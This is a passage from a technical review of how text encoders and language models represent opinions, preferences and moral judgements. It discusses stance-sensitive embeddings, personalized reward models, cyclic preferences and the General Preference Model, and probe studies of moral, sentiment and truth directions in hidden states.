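Further experiments with sentence-T5-XL only partly support the explanation. Training on easy triplets, in which the statement with the same stance also has nearly the same wording, breaks the theorem's condition but still raised accuracy on hard triplets from 48.3% to 71.1%. Training on hard triplets made from the same anchors raised it to 79.9%. Much of the gain seems to come from any training that contrasts opposite stances. The conflict between wording and stance in hard triplets matters more for natural data, where training on them gave 68.5% accuracy and training on easy triplets gave 64.3%, slightly below the untuned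 encoder.

Occasional mistakes by the language model that writes the triplets reduce accuracy only slightly. Swapping the right and wrong answers in 10% of the training triplets hardly changed accuracy on natural data and lowered accuracy on hard triplets by about 3 points. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the smaller GPT-4o-mini worked about as well for training as those by GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o wrote all the hard triplets used for testing, so these checks would not reveal a systematic flaw in how it writes opposite opinions.

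Blair and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 913 of the tuned encoder's remaining errors. It attributed 61% to similar wording and 20.5% to anchors that contained too little information about the person's views. No encoder can recover an opinion that the participant did not express, and this second cause accounted for 73% of the errors in Bowling Green, where comments are short, compared with 6% in the surveys.

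Training on conflicts can also damage an encoder in ways these tests would miss. Sparacino and colleagues tuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B on triplets in which the wrong answer was always on the right topic but the wrong side. On held-out data from the same source, wrong-side retrievals fell from 39.7% to 2%. On a separate set of arguments, however, the share of retrieved texts that took the requested side on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, and from 7.5% to 22.6% for another encoder, Instructor-XL. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse, and found that more varied training data can reduce it in sufficiently powerful models. In the deliberation datasets, nearly all the candidate statements concern the same broad subject, so an encoder could become worse at distinguishing topics without losing much accuracy.

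### Recovering opinion from an unchanged encoder

The other repair leaves the encoder unchanged and uses the 20-dimensional map that Blair and colleagues learned from votes. It is 77.6% accurate on natural triplets, compared with 68.6% for the tuned encoder. In the example about legality, similarity to the anchor became 0.99 for the paraphrase and −0.74 for the reversed version.

A linear map can stretch, combine or discard dimensions, but it cannot create a distinction that the embedding lacks. The original vectors must therefore have contained the information about opinion, but it affected cosine similarity too little to outweigh the wording. A small nonlinear network did worse, with 73.5% on natural triplets and 66.5% on hard ones, probably because it fitted noise in the training votes.

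Much of the information lies along a single axis. Blair and colleagues' map to one dimension reached 70.1% accuracy on natural triplets and 74.0% on hard ones. Accuracy on natural triplets rose to 75.4% with five dimensions, and increasing the number from 20 to 100 did not improve it further. Political scientists have long found something similar when they place legislators on a few axes according to their votes. On average, about 50 labelled triplets on a topic were enough for the maps to outperform the tuned encoder.

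The researchers fitted a separate map for each topic, so the result does not show that one direction represents opinion in general. They suggest that tuning can bring out the part of preferences that is shared across topics, but that recovering the part specific to a topic requires votes on that topic.

Accuracy on natural triplets may also overstate how well the map matches people to opinions. The test participants are new, but in the surveys they rate the same five to ten statements as the training participants. A map could therefore score well partly because training placed the statements almost everyone likes near the middle. This would help less on the hard triplets, where accuracy was 81.1%, because nobody had voted on their rewritten statements.

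Votes alone cannot fully separate opinion from the wording that goes with it. When the researchers fitted the maps to the tuned encoder instead, accuracy on natural triplets barely changed, at 78.0%, but accuracy on hard triplets rose to 87.4%. They hypothesize that some of the original 20 dimensions record wording, which helps on ordinary statements but hurts when wording and opinion conflict. A comparison of the two sets of dimensions fits this account. Averaged across datasets, the cosine was 0.95 for the best-matched directions, 0.80 for the median and 0.17 for the worst, so the two maps have many similar directions but each also has a few of its own.

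*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a simple method that gives each embedding dimension its own weight and leaves the encoder unchanged. It improved encoders' accuracy at telling a paraphrase from a negated sentence by 4.51% on average, but reduced the agreement between embedding similarities and human ratings of similarity in meaning by about 1%. Adjusting an embedding for one kind of similarity may therefore make it somewhat worse for another.

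Rankings can be correct even when distances do not reflect how strongly people feel, so Blair and colleagues also compared similarity with the 0-to-6 ratings in the surveys. In the larger abortion survey, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.42 with the original encoder to 0.54 after tuning and 0.72 with the learned map. In the chatbot survey, the only one on a less political subject, the corresponding correlations were 0.25, 0.39 and 0.33, so it is uncertain how far the results extend beyond politics.

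The benefit for grouping people was smaller still. The researchers clustered Remesh participants by the embeddings of their comments. With the original encoder, participants' approval of comments from their own cluster was 5.6 percentage points higher than their approval of other comments. The gap rose to 6.7 points after tuning and 6.6 with the learned map, though the map's improvement could easily be due to chance.

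These results on human preferences show how much a simple predictor can extract from the content of a text, which is why studies of chat models compare their probes with text encoders. They do not show how a chat model arranges opinions in its hidden states.

### Human-like similarity and human values

An earlier paper, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024), examined whether a model learns human values more easily when its similarities are more human-like. The study used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". People rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and enjoyability, and others rated the similarity of each of the 1,225 possible pairs. The researchers obtained similarities for the same pairs from 16 embedding models and four OpenAI chat models.

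They then gave each set of similarities to a simple learning program. It repeatedly chose one of ten actions, received a reward based on the human rating, and updated its estimates for 1,000 rounds. It estimated the value of an action x from its similarity k to the actions already tried:

estimate(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + α₂ k(x, x₂) + …

where the program learns the weights α from the rewards. This builds in the assumption that similar actions deserve similar scores, so success depends on what counts as similar. Only 25 of the actions were available during learning. The program then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

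Similarities that agreed better with human ones generally led to better choices. The correlation between agreement with people and average reward on the unseen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity and 0.23 for enjoyability. For difficulty it was −0.24, perhaps because difficulty varies widely from person to person. The correlation for morality rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs that combined a tried action with an untried one. This matches their theoretical analysis, in which errors in those similarities do the most harm.

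When the researchers gradually blended the human similarities into each model's own, every model's performance improved. This suggests that human-like similarities help performance, rather than just being common in models that do well for some unrelated reason. As a control, the researchers defined similarity by the length of the description. The program then earned an average morality score of 52 on unseen actions, compared with 71 when it used human similarities.

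People may already consider morality when they judge whether two actions are alike. If so, human similarity ratings work partly because they reflect the values the program has to learn, and embeddings dominated by wording would lack that advantage. The embedding models agreed only modestly with people, with a maximum of 0.32 and a score of 0.20 for all-mpnet-base, which also did badly on the hard triplets. The study covered only 50 actions from one category of moral scenario, rated by English speakers in the United States. When nine chat models chose actions directly, the correlation with reward was only 0.1, but they made so few immoral choices that there was little variation to explain.

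More recent work compares values instead of actions. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines how training a language model on one value changes its behaviour on others. The researchers represented each value as a vector of the model's activations while it applied that value in context, and found that these vectors help predict the side effects of training. They computed vectors for 266 values that appear in real conversations between people and AI systems, then clustered the values. These clusters predicted which values would change together better than existing classifications of language models' values did.

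## Several people, several criteria and cyclic preferences

A reward model gives a reply the same score for every reader. If half the annotators like detailed answers and half like short ones, the Bradley–Terry loss treats their disagreement as noise, and both kinds of answer end up with similar scores. The per-topic maps fitted to deliberation votes avoided this by ranking statements separately for each participant, but they had a text from each participant that could represent that person's opinion. People who judge a chatbot's replies usually supply only comparisons, so researchers have to infer their ideal points from those.

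### Shared ideal points

Chen and colleagues designed PAL for this setting. An ideal point in a space of thousands of dimensions has thousands of coordinates, far too many to estimate from one person's comparisons. PAL therefore learns K shared ideal points, called prototypes, and places each person somewhere among them:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Everyone shares the same prototypes p but has their own weights w, which are never negative and add up to 1. For example, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0), weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an ideal point of (3, 0). Because the weights add up to 1, a new person adds only K − 1 unknown numbers, which PAL estimates from that person's comparisons while keeping the prototypes fixed.

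PAL also learns a transformation f of the model's space. Leaving out the prompt, the chance that a person with ideal point a prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = h(‖f(y) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(a)‖²)

where h is an increasing function with h(0) = ½, such as σ. Because training adjusts f until the transformed distances match people's judgements, PAL could predict choices well even if the original distances were useless for the purpose.

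In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the same person can want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another. This version compares the ideal point with the response by angle. With f as a small two-layer network on top of a fixed model, PAL was about as accurate as much larger reward models on datasets of text summaries and generated images. These datasets are a weak test of how well PAL handles disagreement, because annotators followed strict rubrics that removed much of it. Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on a partly synthetic dataset of people with different personas.

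*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each person weights over shared reward functions instead of shared ideal points. The two approaches are closer than they look. If each reward is minus the squared distance to a prototype, averaging the rewards gives the same ranking as averaging the prototypes, because

w₁‖x − p₁‖² + … + w_K‖x − p_K‖² = ‖x − a‖² + constant

The constant depends on how spread out the prototypes are but not on x. Both approaches predict that someone split equally between a prototype for very short answers and one for very long answers would like medium answers best, which may be wrong for a person who dislikes compromises. The approaches differ if f is nonlinear, because PAL averages the prototypes before transforming them, or if the reward functions are not based on distance.

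Later work has moved from ideal points towards directions. The version of PAL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) scores a response by its dot product with the person's ideal point, so the point acts as a direction. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) learn embeddings and a shared set of preference directions together. Unlike PAL, their method works without a record of who made each comparison. They tested it on control tasks rather than text.

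According to the review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), personal models of this kind don't settle what it means to align a system with "the people" when preferences differ. A developer who releases one chatbot to everyone still has to combine people's rankings, and the combined preferences may not form a ranking.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose three replies, A, B and C, lie on a circle at 0°, 120° and 240°, and three people's ideal points lie on the same circle at 20°, 140° and 260°. Each person prefers nearer replies, so the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. The majority preferences can't be put in a ranking, even though each person's ranking follows distance in the same plane.

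A cycle like this needs at least two dimensions. If the replies and an odd number of ideal points lie on a line, the person with the middle ideal point is on the winning side of every vote (barring ties), so the majority ranks the replies as that person does.

Several criteria can produce cyclic preferences, just as several people can. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models. In 51 of the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle among three models. The search covered every combination of three measures, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count, so the result does not show that cycles are common within a subject.

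*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank responses independently and at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But three people who rank three responses at random produce a cycle in only 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%, and real people's rankings are usually more alike than random ones.

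Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same cycle to show why no scalar reward fits. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Whatever the three scores are, their differences around the cycle cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a win probability of 2/3 only when the score difference is log 2, or about 0.69, so the three differences would have to sum to 2.08. The best compromise is to give all three replies the same score, which predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair.

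### What a finer embedding reveals

The cost of that compromise depends on how far the predictions are from the true probabilities. If the true probability is p and the model predicts q, the extra loss is

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For p = 2/3 and q = 1/2 it is 0.057 per comparison. Dong and colleagues split this excess loss into two parts. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the reward model because their embeddings are the same. Then

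excess loss = average of KL(p‖p̃) + average of KL(p̃‖q)

The first part, the embedding loss, measures what the embedding discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how poorly the model's scores fit the preferences that remain. The split is exact because q depends only on what the embedding preserves.

In their example, each reply has two binary features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). Suppose an embedding keeps only the first feature. A and C look identical, so they must have the same score. A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3, so their average probability of beating B is 1/2. Every comparison looks like a tie, which equal scores fit perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057. An embedding that keeps both features loses no information, so the embedding loss falls to zero, but the cycle becomes visible and the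 agreement cost rises to 0.057.

The total is the same in both cases. More generally, making an embedding finer cannot raise the lowest achievable total, because any scores that were possible before are still possible. The agreement cost may increase, but if the scores are refitted as well as possible, the embedding loss falls by at least as much.

Dong and colleagues also prove something weaker than a steady trade-off. As the embedding becomes finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss never rises. For the agreement cost, they show that a lower bound on the frequency of visible cycles never falls. If the true preferences contain strong cycles, these must become visible once the embedding is fine enough, but the agreement cost itself can rise or fall before then.

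They tested the split on ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They embedded the items with small sentence encoders, grouped items with the same embedding and fitted one score per group. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

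If each embedding refines the previous one, the finer embeddings can express everything the coarser ones can, so that minimum must come from how the scores were obtained. In the tests of direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, the researchers kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so the scores were not the best possible for each embedding. The tests also used general sentence encoders, so they do not show how many cycles the hidden states of a large reward model would reveal.

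Training the embedding and the reward together does not reliably find a good compromise. Dong and colleagues simulated ten rounds of fitting a reward and then making high-scoring responses more common in the data, and the total excess loss rose. They prove that such a process can settle only where all responses in the data have the same score.

### Comparing responses by rotation

A model can represent cycles if it stops giving each response a single score. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced, replaces the reward head with a layer that turns the final hidden state into a short vector v. The score for a pair is

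s(A over B) = (R v_A) · v_B

and A wins with probability σ(s). In two dimensions, R rotates a vector by 90° anticlockwise, turning (x, y) into (−y, x). The operator R is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score. Larger vectors consist of several pairs of coordinates. R rotates each pair separately, and the model adds up the results with weights that depend on the prompt.

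Take unit vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Rotating A gives (0, 1), and its dot product with B is 0.87, so A beats B with probability 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.70 for B over C and for C over A.

How close two vectors are does not determine which one is preferred. Each pair in the triangle has a distance of 1.73 and a cosine of −0.5, and a mirror image of the triangle keeps these values but reverses all three preferences. Among unit vectors in one plane, preferences are strongest between vectors at right angles, while vectors that nearly coincide or point in opposite directions are almost tied.

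Ordinary scores are a special case. If every vector has the form (r, 1), then s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B), which is the Bradley–Terry model. In general, averaging a response's score over all its opponents gives (R v) · m, where m is the mean of all the vectors. This average is a position along a fixed direction. In the triangle, m is zero, so every response averages zero and there is no overall ranking.

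This cycle is also too strong to come from a group of people who each have a consistent ranking. Any one ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three probabilities for a group can add up to at most 2. The cycle with probabilities of 2/3 reaches exactly 2, but the probabilities in this cycle, each about 0.70, add up to 2.11. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes the general test for whether a set of choice probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings.

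*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* explains cycles in a language model's choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings, one of which applies in any given interaction. If this explanation is right, a single fitted utility could look stable without describing any of the orderings well, and a probe trained on it could miss the directions that matter in particular interactions.

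### Tests of the General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues built four test sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings, by changing the criterion between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, while B beats C on helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. A scalar score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 67%, so the best Bradley–Terry results were close to the limit. The test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, but used different pairs. The experiment confirms that the model can represent cycles, but it provides little evidence of how often people's preferences form them.

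On RewardBench, where a reward model must pick the better of two replies, the General Preference Model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with the small model Gemma-2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark compares one pair of replies per prompt, so it contains no cycles, and these gains cannot come from modeling cyclic preferences.

Much of the larger gain disappeared when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained the models again. The table gives average accuracy in their experiments, using the better of two vector sizes for the General Preference Model:

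| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 91.1 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 70.1 |

When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-2B, the General Preference Model scored about the same as the original versions of that size, but the Bradley–Terry baseline scored almost five points higher than the original baseline. They did not repeat the larger versions, one of which scored 82.3% in the original paper.

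Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a chatbot. With one training method and the 2B models, the chatbot trained with the General Preference Model had a higher win rate against GPT-4 Turbo after three rounds (45.6% compared with 42.1%). But its replies were also longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower (36.1% compared with 40.0%).

Huang and colleagues also identify a geometric weakness. In two dimensions, no response can beat every member of a cycle, because a vector beats only those less than 180° ahead of it and the members of a cycle never all fit into half a circle. Four dimensions are enough, because one plane can hold the cycle while the other ranks the dominant response above it. They also claim that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle rules out a dominant response. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and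 their own four-dimensional construction works for cycles of any length.

Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward to the rotational score:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + (R v_A) · v_B

The reward is meant to represent the overall ranking and the vectors only the cycles, which requires the vectors to average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so they probably represented part of the ranking too. The hybrid of reward and vectors scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2 with Gemma-2B and 71.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, each about one point more than the better of the other two models.

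Allowing for cycles can make preferences harder to learn. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which K responses do have true scores. The error bound is about √K times as large for a method that learns each pair separately as for one that estimates scores, which can combine all K − 1 comparisons involving a response. The General Preference Model falls between these two methods because it uses the same vector for a response in every comparison. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models using a separate score from each of the General Preference Model's planes.

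### A match by construction

Researchers fit the geometry to the preferences in all these models. Training moves PAL's responses until distance predicts choices, and does the same with rotation in the General Preference Model. Finding a match between geometry and preference after training is therefore no evidence that a model's ordinary hidden states were arranged that way.

Vectors with enough dimensions can match pairwise comparisons that don't reflect real preferences. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n coordinates can reproduce any table of pairwise scores for n responses. For example, if we decided the six comparisons among four responses by tossing coins, eight coordinates per response would be enough to fit the results perfectly.

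Accuracy on new responses or new people is more informative. PAL's small network takes a fixed model's hidden states as input, so if it predicts new choices, those hidden states must contain information about what people like. That information could still have almost no effect on the distances between the hidden states.

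## Directions for good and bad in language models

The models in the previous section learned their geometry from people's choices. Ordinary language models learn mostly by predicting text, so a direction for good and bad in their hidden states would have to come largely from how people write.

The search for such directions began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted one vector from the other in pairs of words such as "she" and "he", then applied principal component analysis to the differences. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component, then further directions at right angles to it. The first component accounted for most of the variation, and removing it from other words' vectors reduced gender bias.

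### The moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a similar direction for right and wrong in BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in missing words. Right and wrong actions do not come in neat pairs, so the researchers instead chose verbs that earlier work had rated as positive, neutral or negative, such as "love", "help", "lie" and "steal". They put each verb into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the resulting sentence embeddings. The moral direction m is the first principal component of these averages. A phrase with embedding u has the score

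score = u · m

The researchers then rescaled the scores so that "killing people" came out at −1.

29 students and 234 online workers answered yes or no to 117 questions about what one should do. BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the workers'. The table shows some successes and failures, with human answers on a scale from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes).

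| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The direction does more than rate verbs, since "killing time" scores well above "killing people". But "killing time" also scores above "helping old people", and "eating meat" scores almost the same as "eating humans".

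Principal component analysis uses no labels, but the choice of verbs helped it considerably in finding a direction for right and wrong. With the chosen verbs, the first component accounted for 25.6% of the variation. With random verbs, it accounted for 14.7% on average, and its correlation with human answers was moderate at best. The distinction between right and wrong is therefore the main difference among BERT's sentence vectors when researchers select verbs that differ in it, but not in general.

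Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to choose the more acceptable sentence in 966 pairs from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral scenarios. This method was correct for 84% of the pairs. One pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person.

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) extended the method to multilingual and non-English models by machine-translating the verbs and questions. It still compared the results mainly with the human answers collected for the original method, so a low correlation in Arabic or Chinese could reflect a poor translation, a poor model or a real difference in norms.

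In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) built a "fairness" direction by hand for embeddings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The direction is the sum of differences between opposite sentences, including "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful" and "it was joyous" minus "it was sad". Fair and unfair sentences fell in separate regions of the resulting map. But because the direction is partly defined by joy, a pleasant event unrelated to fairness would also tend to score as fair.

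### Four things a direction might carry

The sentence "Torturing prisoners is wrong" contains unpleasant words, concerns a moral topic and gives a verdict on an act. Most readers would also accept it as true. A direction that separates it from "The prisoners ate lunch" could represent any of these properties. Finding out which requires texts in which one property changes while the others stay fixed.

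| Possible content | Control | Result if the direction carries only this |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of words | Change what happens but keep the words equally pleasant or unpleasant | The reading stays the same |
| Moral topic | Reverse the conduct but keep the topic | The reading stays the same |
| Verdict | Compare better and worse conduct on several topics, including non-moral ones | The reading follows which conduct is better |
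| Truth | Use neutral factual statements that the model often misjudges | The reading follows the facts, not the model's answers |

The ETHICS pairs suggest that BERT's direction captures more than topic, because both sentences in a pair are often about the same topic. The pairs are less useful for ruling out sentiment. In one pair, the narrator hides either during a game of hide and seek or because "she was mad I had cheated on her", and the words "mad" and "cheated" could be enough to distinguish the two sentences by sentiment.

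### Pleasant and unpleasant words

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, traced how Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, processes prompts about pain and pleasure. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure, at various intensities. From the first layers, linear probes separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random prompt from one group higher than a random prompt from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

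As a lexical baseline, Bianco and Shiller gave the same kind of classifier only counts of words and word pairs. Its AUC was 0.259, or 0.741 with its predictions reversed. This result is hard to believe, because in the published templates pain prompts contain the word "pain" and pleasure prompts the word "pleasure", so word counts should separate them perfectly. The gap between 0.741 and 1.00 therefore may not show that the hidden states contain more than vocabulary. The probes also had no held-out test, and the templates yield only 36 prompts, so the probes could easily have fitted chance patterns. Bianco and Shiller accept that the early separation could come from wording.

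The information about pain and pleasure had little effect on the model's choice. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts, and added the resulting direction at the last token in layer 15. They measured the model's preference for 2 over 3 as the difference between the two output scores (logits), which was 1.25 before any change. It rose to 2.19 with the strongest push along this direction and fell to −0.31 with the strongest push the opposite way. Small pushes did not change it. An equally strong push along the direction that feeds directly into the outputs "2" and "3" raised the preference to 51. Removing the pain–pleasure component lowered it only to 1.125. Adding the pain–pleasure direction two layers earlier shifted the preference the opposite way.

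A weak effect is unsurprising in this task because pain attached to 3 and pleasure attached to 2 both favour choosing 2. A direction that separates pain from pleasure therefore need not indicate which number to pick. The study also examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses a better control for topic, which Venkatesh considers missing from earlier work on emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts come in sets of three that describe the same situation with good, bad or neutral news, such as being accepted into a PhD programme, being rejected, or receiving an email about it. The score measures how strongly a model favours replies such as "congratulations" over replies such as "sorry" or "okay". In 69% to 85% of sets, depending on the model, good news raised the score above that of the neutral prompt and bad news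 lowered it. A response to the topic alone would have moved the score in the same direction for both good and bad news.

This does not rule out word sentiment, because "accepted" and "rejected" have opposite connotations. Venkatesh also copied hidden states from the good-news and bad-news prompts into the neutral one, one layer at a time. The reported peak was 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news. If correct, this would make it doubtful that pleasant and unpleasant are opposite ends of one direction in one layer. But the paper defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in score. Bad news should lower the score, so unless the calculation ignores the sign, the bad-news peak would be a layer where copying had little effect.

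### Moral topic and verdict

Probes for moral topic are easy to train. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralize. Its six categories are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to separate sentences about one category from neutral sentences with similar wording and structure. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, although each test had only 16 sentences. The labels identify the category a sentence concerns, not whether the conduct is acceptable, so the probes might give the same reading for a kind act and a cruel one.

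The foundations barely affected which sentences lay close together. Reblitz-Richardson clustered the hidden states of moral sentences in the larger OLMo-2 7B without using the foundation labels. Agreement between the clusters and the foundations was at most 0.03, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. This matches the earlier calculation that a property can be easy to read along a direction and still hardly affect distance.

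In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate what a phrase is about from whether it describes something good or bad. They wrote pairs of short phrases, one better than the other, and kept 227 pairs after five people had rated them without knowing the intended categories. In 80 pairs, one phrase is morally better, as in comforting or mocking a crying child. In 107, one is better by standards of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or quality of evidence, as in greeting or avoiding the host of a party. The other 40 describe better and worse things, such as harvests, rather than anyone's conduct.

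The researchers gave these phrases to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". A phrase's score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The gap between the two versions' scores measures the model's preference for the better one.

To find what produces this gap, they tested attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They copied one head's output at a time from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one and measured how far the score moved. Using separate moral pairs, they identified ten important heads in each model. If these heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette or prudence. The ratio of the two shares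 was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

Replacing the output of the ten heads with its average removed about a fifth to a quarter of the gap, for both moral and other norms. It also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, while doing the same to ten random heads removed 1% to 3%. The models therefore use these heads to judge text that the researchers did not write.

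The geometry of the models' hidden states is consistent with this. Liga and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for the worse versions of the non-moral pairs from the average for the better versions. Adding this direction to held-out prompts raised the scores of both versions in all 14 models, for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs. A direction computed from moral pairs alone had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with one computed from the other norms.

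The direction for topic, calculated as the average for moral phrases minus the average for phrases about other norms, has a different effect. Adding it made the models more likely to say that something was a matter of morality, but it lowered the scores of every kind of phrase instead of strengthening moral judgements in particular. Topic may still play a small part in the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing or exchanging a direction linked to moral words reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all.

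Calling the shared direction a "verdict" may be too narrow. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about etiquette and other norms. The heads seem to support a general judgement of good and bad that includes luck. Most of the pairs also differ in a word that carries sentiment, such as "comforting" versus "mocking", so the similar results across norms do not completely rule out sentiment as the explanation.

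A cue word can mislead researchers too. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, to look for features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. In one model, 91 such features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally". Changing the last word to "typically" cut this to 0.007, while ending neutral prompts in "morally" raised their activation from 0.001 to 0.096, so these features mostly detect the word "morally". BERT's moral direction avoids this problem because every verb appeared in the same questions.

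In the test most relevant to a study of preferences, the models chose between the two versions, labelled A and B, and picked the better one about 90% of the time. Removing the ten heads still reduced the gap by more than a fifth, but this had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets of ten in only six or seven of the 14 models. A mechanism that produces words of approval may therefore be only part of how a model chooses.

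### Approval and truth

The word "right" in a model's output may mean that an act is good or that a statement is correct. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that one direction represents both. They asked Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then took a subset with roughly equal numbers of supported and opposed statements and computed the first principal component of the hidden states at the last token. This judgement axis accounted for 26% of the variation in layer 28 of 48, and position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice.

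Steering along the axis also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. When the model had to choose between two words, steering shifted its choice for pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect for "apple" and "banana". Steering therefore does not just bias the model toward one answer position.

The test of truth used claims about the order of letters, such as "a" coming before "b", which have no obvious sentiment. Lu and colleagues computed a separate first principal component for this task. The claims' positions along the two axes had a correlation of 0.995. The corresponding correlation was 0.964 for a valence axis, computed from the hidden states as the model classified single words as positive or negative.

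A model's agreement with a statement is still different from the statement's truth, and the model's mistakes can separate the two. Gemma-2-9B answered only 51% of the letter questions correctly. Positions in its hidden states predicted its own answers with an AUC of 1.00 but the correct answers with an AUC of only 0.71. In seven of the eight models tested, the model's own answers were easier to predict than the correct ones. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an AUC of 0.94 for its own answers and 0.999 for the correct ones, so its hidden states contained information that its answers did not always reflect.

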